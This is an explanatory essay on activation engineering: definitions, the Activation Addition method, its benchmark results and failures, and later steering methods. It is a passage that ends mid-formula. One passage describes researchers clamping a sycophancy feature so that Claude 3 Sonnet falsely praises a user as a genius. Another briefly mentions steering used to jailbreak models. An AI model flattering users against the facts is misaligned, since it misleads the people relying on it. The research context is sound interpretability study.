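# Activation engineering: the broad definition, the narrow definition, and the place of Activation Addition

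## What activations are and where a language model can be changed

Activation engineering controls a language model by changing its internal state, the numbers it computes while it runs, rather than by rewording the request or retraining the model. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term along with a new method, Activation Addition (ActAdd), which adds a vector to that internal state. Some researchers have since used the term for any deliberate change to the internal state, and others only for adding vectors to it.

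### From text to the next token

A large language model takes in text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Tokens are whole words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. The model looks up a vector for each token in the prompt, called the token embedding, and from then on works only with vectors. A forward pass is one run from input tokens to next-token probabilities. A decoding rule then picks a token, the software appends it to the text, and the model runs again for the next one.

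Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) included models with 24 layers (a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters), 32 layers (Llama 3.1 8B) and 40 layers (Llama 2 13B). At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which has the same length at every layer (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B). Each layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds the update to it.

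Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the step out in full. With h_ℓ for the stream after layer ℓ, and leaving out a rescaling step that they also leave out,

$$m_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = m_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(m_\ell).$$

Attn is the attention module, which brings in information from other token positions. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. Applying the step over and over gives

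$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(m_k)\big),$$

where h_0 is the token embedding. So the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything that the layers below have added to it.

This sum is why modifying the stream works. If an experimenter adds a vector at layer 10, it enters the sum like any layer's contribution, and all later layers compute on the result, though one of them may write something that cancels it. Attention also carries the effect to later token positions, but not to earlier ones, because each position in these models attends only to itself and the positions before it.

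### Weights, activations and what "frozen" means

An activation is a vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position while it processes text. People intervene most often on the residual stream, but the output of a single attention head or an MLP is also an activation.

Weights, unlike activations, are the entries of the matrices inside Attn and MLP, and they determine how one vector turns into the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey for policymakers by more than 100 experts, describes them as the strengths of the connections between a network's nodes. Llama 3.1 8B applies the same roughly eight billion weights to every text, but its activations change with the text and differ from token to token. With one residual-stream vector counted per layer, there are 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 activations at each token position.

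During training, developers show the model examples and repeatedly adjust its weights to improve its predictions. Inference is the later use of the model to produce outputs from inputs. A frozen model is one whose weights the intervention leaves unchanged; *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses "fixed-weight" for the same thing. The term "frozen" is a little misleading, because the model still computes new activations for every token, and an experimenter can overwrite those without changing the weights. When she stops overwriting them, the model works as it did before. She can also use an optimiser to search for a good vector to add, since only the model's own weights have to stay fixed.

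### Five places to intervene

Turner and colleagues sort the ways of influencing a pretrained model by which of five places they change. Lee and colleagues use the same five.

- Weights. To make a general model better at reading medical scans, developers can train it further on a large collection of radiological images (the example comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Knowledge editing also belongs here. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT alter the weights of chosen MLPs in order to change a particular fact.
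- Decoding. The forward pass stays as it is, and only the rule for picking a token changes. Lowering the "temperature" makes likely tokens win more often. A cruder version sets the probability of a swear word to zero. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) proposes interventions at this end of the process, on the logits, the raw scores from which the probabilities come.
- The prompt. The user adds "Answer in lowercase" to the question.
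- Token embeddings. In "soft prompting", an optimiser learns a few vectors that correspond to no word in the vocabulary, and the software feeds them to the model alongside the embeddings of the real prompt.
- Activations. Turner and colleagues record the activations for "Love" and for "Hate", subtract one set from the other, and add the difference to the stream while the model continues some other sentence.

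More than one of these routes can often serve the same goal. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make models answer in lowercase both by written instruction and by changing activations. They ran 1,014 English questions through several models with and without the instruction, and built vectors from the differences in activations. Then they added such a vector while a model answered new questions that contained no instruction. Qwen3-8B answered entirely in lowercase on 85% of the new questions with a vector made by averaging the differences, on 97.5% with the written instruction, and on none with neither. The 85% is somewhat inflated, because they chose the layer and the strength on the same 200 questions for which they report the score. They also tried to make models end every answer with "Hope this helps!" For Qwen3-8B, the written instruction again worked on 97.5%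 of the questions, while none of the activation methods worked on any.

A reworded prompt also changes the activations, at every layer, and so do new weights. At the fifth place in the list, somebody alters an activation directly, in the middle of the computation, and leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged. Cai and colleagues distinguish these interventions by the variable each one replaces. Prompting replaces the context x with another context, fine-tuning replaces the parameters ϑ with ϑ + δϑ, and an activation intervention replaces the activation h. All three lead to a distribution over outputs, so one can compare them by that distribution.

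Soft prompting comes closest to changing activations, because the embedding h_0 is also the bottom of the residual stream. Turner and colleagues still treat the two as separate. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) also excludes both soft prompting and decoding methods. It surveys methods that act on a model's intermediate representations without fully replacing them.

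### The general formula and the additive one

Write h for an activation before the intervention and h' for the activation that the rest of the model receives in its place. The most general way to describe an intervention is then

$$h' = F(h),$$

where F is any operation that takes an activation and returns another of the same length. Wehner and colleagues define an "activation steering function" along these lines, with a second input for whatever object encodes the target concept. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) likewise has one function per layer, from activations to activations.

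The special case is

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where v is a steering vector that does not depend on h, and the number α sets its strength. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) calls this the "conventional additive intervention", with other letters. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) has it in exactly this form, and Lee and colleagues use it to describe ActAdd.

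A toy example with three numbers instead of 4,096 shows the effect of the restriction on v. Take v = (0, 1, 1) and α = 2. The activation (2, −1, 0.5) becomes (2, 1, 2.5), and the activation (−3, 0, 4) becomes (−3, 2, 6). Adding αv changes every activation by the same amount, (0, 2, 2). Now let F set the first number to zero instead. The same two activations become (0, −1, 0.5) and (0, 0, 4). The first number falls by 2 in one case and rises by 3 in the other, so no single αv can produce both changes. Real methods set the component along a chosen direction in the activation space to zero, to remove whatever the model has represented there.

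The condition that v stays fixed is essential, because any F can be written as an addition if v may vary: F(h) = h + (F(h) − h). *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* describes its changes as additive, but a control rule computes each added vector from the current activation, so the method belongs under F(h). The change that Lee and colleagues make also depends on h. They add a constant refusal vector only if the activation resembles a stored "condition vector" closely enough, as it does for harmful requests. In their example, the steered model refuses to write a story that glorifies suicide but still answers a question about countries that use the euro.

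The additive formula does not specify where in the model or at which token positions to add the vector. Turner and colleagues add theirs to the input of one chosen layer. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* adds vectors at every layer, but only at the last token position. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* adds the vector to the output of the attention module. The same α also produces changes of different sizes in different papers, because they scale the vector differently. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* uses vectors of length one, Turner and colleagues keep the raw difference between two prompts, and Cai and colleagues, in their lowercase experiment, define α as a ratio to the length of the residual-stream vector.

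Too small an α may do nothing, and too large a one can make the text fall apart, as Lee and colleagues note. Cai and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect something of the sort. Let ψ(h) be any smooth score that depends on the activation through the remaining layers, for example the log-odds that the model's next token begins a refusal. Then

$$\psi(h + \alpha v) - \psi(h) = \alpha\,\nabla\psi(h)\cdot v + r, \qquad |r| \le \tfrac{1}{2} M \alpha^2 \lVert v \rVert^2.$$

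The gradient ∇ψ(h) is how fast the score changes as h moves in each direction, and M bounds how sharply the score curves nearby. Doubling α doubles the first term but quadruples the bound on the error r. The score therefore changes roughly in proportion to α when α is small, but the formula may be far off when α is large. The gradient also depends on h, so the same vector may change the score a lot in one context and barely at all in another. Cai and colleagues stress that this result is local, so it does not imply that one vector works well across all prompts.

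### Two definitions, and the place of ActAdd

Broadly defined, activation engineering is any modification F of activations at inference time made to control a model's output.

Under the narrow definition, activation engineering means making vectors and adding them to the forward passes of a frozen language model. The formula h + αv is the simplest case.

Both definitions come from the same paper by Turner and colleagues, which gives the broad one in the abstract and the narrow one in the related work section. Later papers could use either, and *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), for instance, gives a version of the broad one.

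ActAdd satisfies both definitions, so whether it founded the field or joined an existing class of methods depends on the history, not on which definition is used. Turner and colleagues themselves name an "early antecedent" from 2020, the Plug-and-Play Language Model, which used a classifier to push a model's activations towards a chosen attribute.

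## Activation Addition: the method and its reported results

ActAdd needs only a "contrast pair", two short prompts that differ in the property the user wants. It does not use a classifier or an optimiser. Turner and colleagues described the method in a blog post in May 2023 and then in a paper, which they extended in 2024. Most of their results come from GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. For the toxicity and sentiment benchmarks, they used OPT 6.7B and Llama 3 8B.

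### The algorithm

The user supplies the contrast pair ($p_+$ and $p_-$), the prompt that the model should continue, a layer l, and an "injection coefficient" c, which is the α of the general formula.

1. The software splits both contrast prompts into tokens and pads the shorter one on the right, usually with spaces, until they have the same number of tokens.
2. The model runs on $p_+$, and the software records the residual stream at every token position just before layer l. It does the same for $p_-$.
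3. The software subtracts the recording for $p_-$ from the recording for $p_+$, position by position.
4. It multiplies the difference by c.
5. The model runs on the user's prompt as far as layer l, where the software adds the scaled difference to the stream, beginning at the first token.
6. The model carries on from layer l with the altered stream, and the decoding rule picks the next token in the usual way.

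At each position i that the contrast prompts cover, the stream entering layer l therefore becomes

$$h'_i = h_i + c\,(h^+_i - h^-_i),$$

and at all later positions it stays as it was. The added vector differs from one position to the next, but it does not depend on the activations of the user's prompt, so the method is additive in the sense defined above.

Contrast prompts are usually shorter than the prompt the model is continuing, so the addition directly changes only the first few positions. The algorithm also allows the addition to start at a later position. Turner and colleagues found that later positions gave stronger steering, but that changing the last position reliably broke the syntax, perhaps because attention then cannot blend the change in. In all their reported experiments, they started the addition at the front of the prompt.

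They found the layer l and coefficient c by trial and error, usually searching layers 6 to 24 and coefficients from 3 to 20. Their "Love" vector worked best when added before layer 6, and a vector for conspiracy theories before layer 23. Settings that worked for one vector tended to work for similar ones in the same model, so users do not have to search from scratch every time. The method requires access to the model's internals, which commercial interfaces generally do not give.

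The two prompts don't have to be a word and its opposite. For example, "I love talking about weddings" minus "I hate talking about weddings" steers a model towards weddings, even though the subtraction might seem to cancel out the topic they share.

### A worked example with one number per token

Turner and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with an imaginary model whose residual stream holds a single number at each position. The user's prompt is "I love dogs", the contrast pair is "wedding" and an empty prompt, and the addition happens before layer 6 with c = 1. GPT-2's software puts a marker in front of every text, so "I love dogs" has four positions and "wedding" has two.

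| Entering layer 6 | Marker | "I" | "love" | "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love dogs" | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| "wedding" | −10 | 36 | – | – |
| Sum | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |

The number at "dogs" is still 5 when it enters layer 6. By the end of the pass it is 15, instead of the unsteered model's 12, because attention in the later layers brings in information from the altered positions.

This illustration leaves out the subtraction. Both contrast prompts begin with the same marker and nothing comes before it, so the model computes −10 there for each, and the difference is −10 − (−10) = 0. The marker's column should therefore stay at −10. Turner and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that a vector made from a pair of prompts never changes that position. At "I", the software would subtract whatever the model computes for the space that pads the empty prompt. If that value were 6, the addition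 would be 36 − 6 = 30, and the stream at "I" would become 50 instead of 56.

Subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" gives a steering vector. Adding this vector before layer 6 with a coefficient of +5 made Llama-1-13B continue "I hate you because" with "you are the best person in my life", where the unsteered model wrote "you are a liar". With the same contrast pair, GPT-2-XL's continuation changed from "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

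Activation Addition can change the residual stream by a large amount. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at layer 20 is about as long as the residual stream vector it is added to, and it needs a coefficient of +10 to work well, which makes it nearly ten times as long. Because each layer rescales the stream before processing it, Turner and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the layer's input at those positions comes from the steering vector and a tenth from the user's words. Cai and colleagues' approximation is for small α, so it is not guaranteed to hold for changes this large.

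The anger vector is large, but its size alone does not explain its effect. Turner and colleagues tested this by drawing random vectors and scaling them to the length of the anger vector. At the length that corresponds to c = 1, they saw no clear effect on the text. At ten times that length, the outputs shifted noticeably but stayed about as coherent as before, so GPT-2-XL is robust to a good deal of noise. Over dozens of prompts, the random vector also changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did.

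### The wedding experiments

The most detailed tests all concern weddings. Turner and colleagues had GPT-2-XL continue the sentence "I went up to my friend and said", adding "weddings" minus a blank at c = 1. They tried every layer and sampled 200 continuations of 40 tokens for each. At the best layer, over 90% of the continuations contained a wedding-related word such as "bride" or "honeymoon", against about 2% without steering. The criterion is lenient, since a text that repeats "wedding" in broken sentences would pass. They had also picked the opening sentence to give the model a chance to bring up weddings.

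Their test on existing text is harder to satisfy by accident. OpenWebText is a large collection of web pages, from which they drew 300,000 documents, half of them with at least one wedding word. They then measured how well the model predicted each next token with and without the vector, this time added before layer 16. If X is the average change in the log-probability of the correct token, the perplexity ratio is

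$$\text{ratio} = e^{-X},$$

so a value below 1 means that steering improved the predictions. (The paper prints the minus sign in front of the exponential, which would make every ratio negative.) A vector that only made the model blurt out wedding words would raise the perplexity of ordinary prose about weddings, because most of the words in such prose are not wedding words.

They ran the same test with the word "weddings" typed in front of every sentence in place of the vector.

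| Perplexity ratio | ActAdd | "weddings" in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding-related text | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Other text | 0.994 | 1.132 |

On wedding-related text, a ratio of 0.875 means that the correct token received about 14% more probability on geometric average. The typed word helped almost as much there, but unlike the vector, it made predictions on other text clearly worse. This is decent evidence that the vector's effect differs from that of adding a word to the prompt. It is weaker evidence that the vector works better than ordinary prompting, since few users would steer a model by putting a single word in front of an unrelated sentence.

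In 500 of the documents, steering made the token "bride" about five times as likely and also raised the probabilities of "wedding", "married" and "dress". The probabilities of "OG" and "08" rose too, for no obvious reason. The steered model also got worse at predicting null characters, which the researchers could not explain either.

A second test of the extra-word idea used anger. If ActAdd only inserted a word, adding the difference between the token embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" should be enough to make the output angry. Turner and colleagues added that difference at layer 20 and saw hardly any anger. Using the difference between activations from just before layer 2 gave noticeably angrier text, though some samples were friendly, and using activations from layer 20 itself gave the strongest effect. They conclude that the early layers compute much of what makes the vector work. However,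 part of the gap could come from the size of the vectors because, as they note, the residual stream has a much smaller norm before the first layers than at layer 20.

They also tried adding only the first n of the wedding vector's 1,600 numbers on six different prompts. The frequency of wedding words rose fairly smoothly as n grew. But on the prompt about the friend, adding the first 1,120 numbers produced more wedding words than adding all 1,600. A reader suggested that the full vector may have overshot at that coefficient. Varying n and the coefficient together could test this.

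### Toxicity and sentiment

Turner and colleagues compared Activation Addition with other methods on two standard benchmarks, using the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. One, RealToxicityPrompts, consists of sentence openings that can lead a model into abusive text. The researchers drew 1,000 openings at random, repeated the draw five times, and used Perspective, an automatic service, to score the continuations for toxicity. Steering lowered OPT's score by about a sixth, from 0.134 to 0.112, and Llama 3's by about a twentieth, from 0.114 to 0.108. They report that both drops are statistically significant.

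The text also became less natural. For OPT, "disfluency" rose from 8.9 to 13.8. This is the perplexity that another language model, OpenAI's davinci-002, assigned to each continuation.

The sentiment test starts from IMDb film reviews. The model must continue a positive review in a negative tone, or a negative review in a positive tone, and a separate classifier determines whether it succeeded. The other two methods in the table, FUDGE and PREADD, both intervene at decoding.

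| | Positive to negative: success | Disfluency | Negative to positive: success | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.175 | 8.95 | 0.445 | 9.38 |
| OPT, ActAdd | 0.432 | 24.2 | 0.564 | 20.95 |
| OPT, prompting | 0.307 | 53.5 | 0.365 | 50.9 |
| PREADD, on OPT | 0.631 | 68.4 | 0.624 | 67.1 |
| FUDGE | 0.532 | 25.1 | 0.551 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3, unsteered | 0.138 | 5.8 | 0.417 | 6.09 |
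| Llama 3, ActAdd | 0.268 | 8.6 | 0.669 | 15.2 |

ActAdd clearly changes sentiment in both directions and in both models. The claim that it was the state of the art for turning negative into positive is less well supported, because it relies on ActAdd's score of 0.669 with Llama 3, while PREADD was run on the older OPT. On OPT, ActAdd scored 0.564 and PREADD scored 0.624. Both rival methods did better than ActAdd at turning positive into negative.

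The fluency scores for PREADD and ActAdd are not directly comparable, so PREADD's much worse scores are not a good reason to prefer ActAdd. PREADD's scores come from a different scoring model, davinci-001, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The sampling settings also differ. Turner and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 30% of the probability, and they penalised repetition. The published figures for the other methods were produced without either restriction.

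The prompting row is also odd, because asking OPT for a positive continuation appears to work less often (0.365) than leaving it unsteered (0.445). Turner and colleagues computed the unsteered figure themselves, and they note that the PREADD paper reports a much lower one. If the prompting figure comes from that paper, the two rows come from different experiments. They cite outperforming prompting as a sign that activation additions may bring out abilities that prompts cannot, but these numbers are too inconsistent to support that.

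### Side effects

Turner and colleagues tested whether steering reduces the model's general knowledge. They used ConceptNet, a set of 29,774 general-knowledge sentences that are each missing the last word. For example, "A salad spinner is used to remove" should end in "water". They kept only the sentences whose answer is a single token, then measured how often the right word was among the model's top predictions, for a range of cut-offs. The results were nearly the same with and without the wedding vector.

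This result is reassuring about one vector and one kind of recall in GPT-2-XL. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine reasoning. The result also does not carry over to vectors with much larger coefficients, since the wedding vector needed only c = 1 in their main tests, while the anger vector needed c = 10. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), evaluations of steering are still fragmented, each covering only some side effects and some methods. Even AxBench, a benchmark with 500 steering targets, checks for unwanted effects only through fluency and instruction following.

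### Where it failed

Some of the failures come from steering too strongly. Turner and colleagues introduce the method with pairs such as "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly", but at layer 20 and coefficient +100 this pair turned GPT-2-XL's text into fragments. Other failures seem to come from the kind of behavior they wanted. They tried to install a rule with the prompt "Whenever I say the word goose I follow it with the special phrase AAAAHHHH", minus "I can say goose", but the steered model produced garbled threats and did not follow the rule. A fixed vector may push a text towards a topic or a mood, but this rule requires the model to do something only after a certain word.

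Vectors did not always work in other models either. The wedding vector had much the same effect in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, as in GPT-2-XL. But three of the five vectors listed for Llama-1-13B failed: anger, a vector against describing injuries, and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France". The last of these had made GPT-2-XL send visitors to the Vatican.

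Turner and colleagues also selected their showcase examples to some extent. They tried contrast pairs until they found some that worked, and printed the most compelling of the first three completions for each. They dropped one of twelve vectors because its first three completions were poor. However, they report all of this, and the examples still worked when they reran them with sampling settings chosen by an outside researcher who did not know theirs.

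In May 2023 the researchers tried to make GPT-2-XL write French by adding "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" before layer 6 at coefficient +5, but after about an hour of searching they had found no vector that worked. A reader then got further with the smallest GPT-2 model. The reader cut a sentence into fragments, wrote versions that begin in English and switch to French at different points, and combined 56 additions built from them. The steered model switched to text that looked like French, though much of it was not real words. This model could barely write French even without steering, and when given a French prompt it drifted into Spanish.

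### Does the method need the second prompt?

Subtraction removes whatever the two recordings have in common, such as the activation at the opening marker, and keeps what distinguishes them. Turner and colleagues say that adding the activations for $p_+$ alone works less well. In their example, GPT-2-XL steered with "Love" minus a blank continued "I hate you because" with "you're a jerk". But the missing "Hate" is not the only difference between this failure and the successes. In this example they added the vector before layer 10 with coefficient +3, whereas they recommend layer 6 for the love vector and use +5 in their Llama example.

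One commenter on the 2023 post tested whether subtraction helps by generating completions with 5 × "Love" and with 5 × ("Love" − "Hate"), then rating them blind. The commenter rated "Love" alone as more loving 15 times and the difference as more loving 12 times. Each was rated more coherent 13 times, and several comparisons were ties. A split of 15 to 12 is well within chance, so the test provides no evidence that subtraction helps for this pair, but with one rater and so few comparisons, it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

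The commenter had first suspected a constant offset in the residual stream. Subtraction would cancel such an offset, and the software in use might already have removed it. The commenter withdrew this explanation after learning that the software leaves the model's computations unchanged. One of the researchers replied that they preferred pairs because of early tests with other prompts, and that there was no experiment to cite. The second prompt may therefore be unnecessary for "Love" and "Hate", but nobody in the exchange tested whether the same holds for longer prompts, where the shared part is larger.

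### ActAdd as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still compare new methods with ActAdd, but they often use the name for a different algorithm from the one above. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) compute the difference between the mean activations of two datasets, such as harmless and harmful requests, at each layer. They use the name ActAdd for adding α times that difference to the stream. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) uses ActAdd for the difference between contrasting prompts, and Contrastive Activation Addition for the version that averages over many examples.

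Nguyen and colleagues use control engineering to criticize ActAdd. If a thermostat heats in proportion to how far the room is below the target temperature, and heat keeps leaking out, the room never quite reaches the target, because the heating weakens as the gap closes. Engineers call the remaining gap a steady-state error. Nguyen and colleagues argue that adding α times the difference at every layer is also proportional control, and they prove that an error remains whenever the layers keep disturbing the stream. Their alternative, PID Steering, also adds up the differences from earlier layers, so that the correction grows while a small gap persists, and it damps changes that come too fast.

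They report that PID Steering consistently outperforms existing approaches at reducing toxicity, jailbreaking models and controlling the style of images. The tests include ActAdd as one of three steering schemes and use Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. ActAdd was tested in its dataset form, so that form did worse than PID Steering. Neither the proof nor the comparison applies directly to the original method, which uses one pair of prompts and one layer and is not a controller that acts layer after layer.

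Comparisons are harder still when methods measure steering strength differently. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares ActAdd with two methods that turn activations towards a target direction. The strength of those two is an angle from 0° to 180°, while ActAdd's is a whole-number coefficient from −10 to 10. The same coefficient turns a short activation much further than a long one, so no single coefficient corresponds to a given angle.

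*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports gains on AxBench of 0.36 to 0.47 points, or 75% to 151%, over steering by a difference of means, which is close to what Nguyen and colleagues call ActAdd. The new method still adds a single direction at a single layer, as ActAdd does, but finds that direction differently. Written prompts still scored higher on that benchmark than any of the activation methods.

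## The broad definition: any inference-time change to activations that controls output

Turner's team coined the phrase "activation engineering" in a blog post about GPT-2-XL, published on 13 May 2023, for "techniques which steer models by modifying their activations". They presented it as a complement to prompt engineering and fine-tuning, and called activation additions "an instance" of it. Their other example was ablating an attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention module. Ablation overwrites the head's output, usually with zeros or with the output's average over many texts, and requires no contrast pair or steering vector. The later layers then run without that head's contribution.

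The broad definition fits the team's earlier work on a small network of 3.7 million parameters that moves a mouse through a maze towards some cheese. They recorded the network's activations for the same maze with and without the cheese. When they subtracted the difference, the "cheese vector", from the network's activations, the mouse mostly behaved as if the cheese were not there. They also found that setting a single activation to +5.5 often sent the mouse to a corresponding place in the maze. Subtracting the cheese vector resembles the later ActAdd, but setting an activation to +5.5 replaces its value instead of adding to it. A term limited to additions or to language models would have excluded some of the team's own work.

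In the October 2024 version of the paper, Turner and colleagues define activation engineering as "the inference-time modification of activations in order to control (or steer) model outputs". They write that they "unify past literature on related topics" under the term, so they meant it to cover methods older than their own.

### Later uses of the term

Most later definitions keep the first two conditions. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* describes "a set of techniques that modify the internal activations" of a pretrained model during inference, and its examples include ActAdd and the classifier-guided Plug-and-Play Language Model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) use the name "activation steering" for a similarly broad "family of techniques" that change activations during a forward pass to influence behaviour. They include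 "concept scrubbing", which suppresses a concept. Lee and colleagues treat activations as one of five places to intervene.

Later papers also use the broad definition. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, call activation engineering a "fourth strategy" beside prompting, trainable decoding and fine-tuning. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) is about a figure of speech that language models overuse, in which a writer corrects a phrase to sharpen it ("a good film, no, a great one"). It describes a line of work that manipulates a model's activations "rather than its weights or its output distribution". It proposes, but does not test, averaging the difference in activations between emphatic and plain paraphrases and subtracting that average from the residual stream.

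Sources agree less on the third condition, the purpose. *Activation Engineering* (2023), a tag page on the forum LessWrong, defines the term as "the direct manipulation of activation vectors inside of a trained machine learning model". It mentions steering only as something the manipulation can "potentially" do. David Udell, a co-author of the post and the paper, last edited that text in August 2023. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives activation engineering two aims: understanding how a model represents features, and then using that understanding for control.

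*Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) defines the term most broadly, as "a class of interpretability method" for working out what a model's components do, though it adds that the methods can also influence behaviour. Its examples include causal mediation analysis, which researchers used in 2020 to find the components responsible for gender bias in language models, and work that uses a vision network's activations to tell whether an image resembles the training data. As described there, the vision work only reads activations and doesn't change them, so it doesn't meet even the loosest version of the broad definition.

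### Whether the purpose matters

Under the tag page's wording, every head ablation is activation engineering, but under the abstract's wording, an ablation counts only if someone does it to change the output. A researcher who zeroes a head to find out whether it handles gendered pronouns is studying the model, so her ablation wouldn't count under the abstract's wording, even though she may run exactly the same code as someone steering the model. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ablation "can also be seen as activation engineering", but noted that researchers mostly use it for interpretation.

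One experiment can change activations both to measure a model and to control its output. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "Talk in prose. What is time?" and overwrites one attention head at a time with the value it would have had if the prompt had asked for verse. She ranks the heads by how much each makes an answer in verse more likely, which is only a measurement. Then she overwrites the top-ranked heads all at once, and the model answers in verse. The operation is arguably the same in both steps, though she uses it for different purposes.

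Still, there are good reasons to keep the purpose in the definition. Engineers routinely round activations to fewer digits to make a model run faster. This modifies activations at inference time and changes some outputs, but people don't call it activation engineering. Adding random noise to activations also changes the next-token probabilities, but it does not push the text towards anything the experimenters have chosen. The team's notice about the paper, *gpt2 steering paper announcement*, usefully describes activation engineering as modifying activations "to predictably alter" behaviour.

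### The case for defining the class by place

"Fine-tuning" and "prompt engineering" each name a part of the system that people change. The first term does not specify an optimiser or a training set, the second does not specify what to write in the prompt, and both have stayed in use longer than many particular techniques. If "activation engineering" works in the same way, it can also stay in use while the techniques change. Since 2023, researchers have moved from using one pair of prompts to averaging over datasets, and on to conditional rules and feedback controllers. If the term were defined by technique, they would have to ask at each step whether the new method still counted as activation engineering.

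Adding a vector, zeroing an attention head and overwriting an activation value all require access to the model's internals. They also take up no space in the prompt, and the original model is restored as soon as the intervention stops. Not every advantage listed in the 2023 post applies to all these operations. For example, a user can strengthen the effect of an added vector by raising its coefficient from 3 to 4, but zeroing a head has no adjustable strength.

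Wehner and colleagues classify the methods by operation, layer, model component and token position. They also distinguish interventions that are independent of the input from those that switch on and off with it or adjust their strength to it. Researchers can test which of these choices matters by varying one and holding the rest fixed.

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, using sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks trained to approximate each activation in the middle of the model as a weighted sum of "features". The largest has about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 are active at any one token. To steer with a feature, they "clamp" it, or fix its weight at some value. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude replied without steering that the saying was old. With a feature for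 sycophantic praise clamped to five times its highest observed value, it called the saying brilliant and the user a genius.

For a few such cases, they then took the difference in activations between the positive and negative example texts that had led them to the feature, and steered along it. This is close to what ActAdd does. In most cases, steering this way did not change the behaviour as expected, even where clamping did. The test is limited because the researchers were comparing their own method with an alternative built from very few examples, and they say such vectors may do better in other conditions. But both methods fall under the broad definition and changed the same model's activations for the same purpose, so the result is evidence about how to choose a direction.

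However, methods can be compared without sharing a name. Braun and colleagues compared steering with prompting, though nobody puts the two in the same class. They tried to control the sentiment, topic, reading level or toxicity of summaries written by 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Their steering vectors were mean differences over 100 contrasting samples. On news articles, the smallest Llama model had an average sentiment score of −0.08 with a neutral prompt. The results for more positive summaries were as follows.

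| Llama 1B, news summaries | Sentiment score |
|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 |
| Prompt asking for optimism | 0.27 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 0.20 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 0.79 |

Prompting was less effective than steering in smaller models but about as effective in larger ones. It also left the quality of the summaries almost unchanged, whereas steering strengths above 2 led to invented facts and then to repetition. The two methods worked best together. With an encouraging prompt, Gemma 12B needed a steering strength of about 0.5 to shift sentiment as much as a strength of about 1.5 did without the prompt. This would be expected if prompts and activations are separate controls, as the parallel between "prompt engineering" and "activation engineering" implies, but two well-chosen prompts might also reinforce each other.

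### The objection from prompting

Defining activation engineering as any inference-time change to activations that controls the output seems to include too much. A user who types "Answer in lowercase" changes the activations of later tokens at every layer, at inference time, to control the output. Prompt engineering would then be a branch of activation engineering rather than its counterpart, and the broad definition would lose the parallel that makes it attractive.

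The 2023 post contains a sharper form of this problem. Imagine a model whose residual stream is zero at every position before the first layer. Now take the embeddings e(p) of some prompt p, treat them as a steering vector, and add them there with a coefficient of 1:

$$0 + 1 \cdot e(p) = e(p) = h_0.$$

The model now runs exactly as it would on p, so prompting is activation addition at layer 0 with coefficient +1. The researchers conclude that activation additions generalise prompts in this sense, but they warn against interpreting most activation additions as prompts.

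Defenders of the broad definition can reply that only direct manipulation counts, and the forum's definition already includes the word "direct". They can define a manipulation as direct if some part of the model receives a value other than the one the previous part produced. ActAdd, head ablation and clamping meet this test. An ordinary prompt does not, because the first layer receives the token embeddings and each later layer receives what the previous layer produced. Fine-tuning does not either, because the model's layers compute different values but still pass them on unaltered. The all-zero model is not a counterexample, because it is only a redescription, and nobody replaces a stream of zeros in an actual run on p.

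A critic could still call this a matter of bookkeeping. If a suitable prompt could produce every state that steering produces, the distinction would concern the route alone. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that it could not. Write G for the model's own computation, which produces the activation at position i from the earlier activations and the current token s_i. They study steering that adds the same vector at every position:

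$$\tilde r_i = G(\tilde r_{<i}, s_i) + \lambda v.$$

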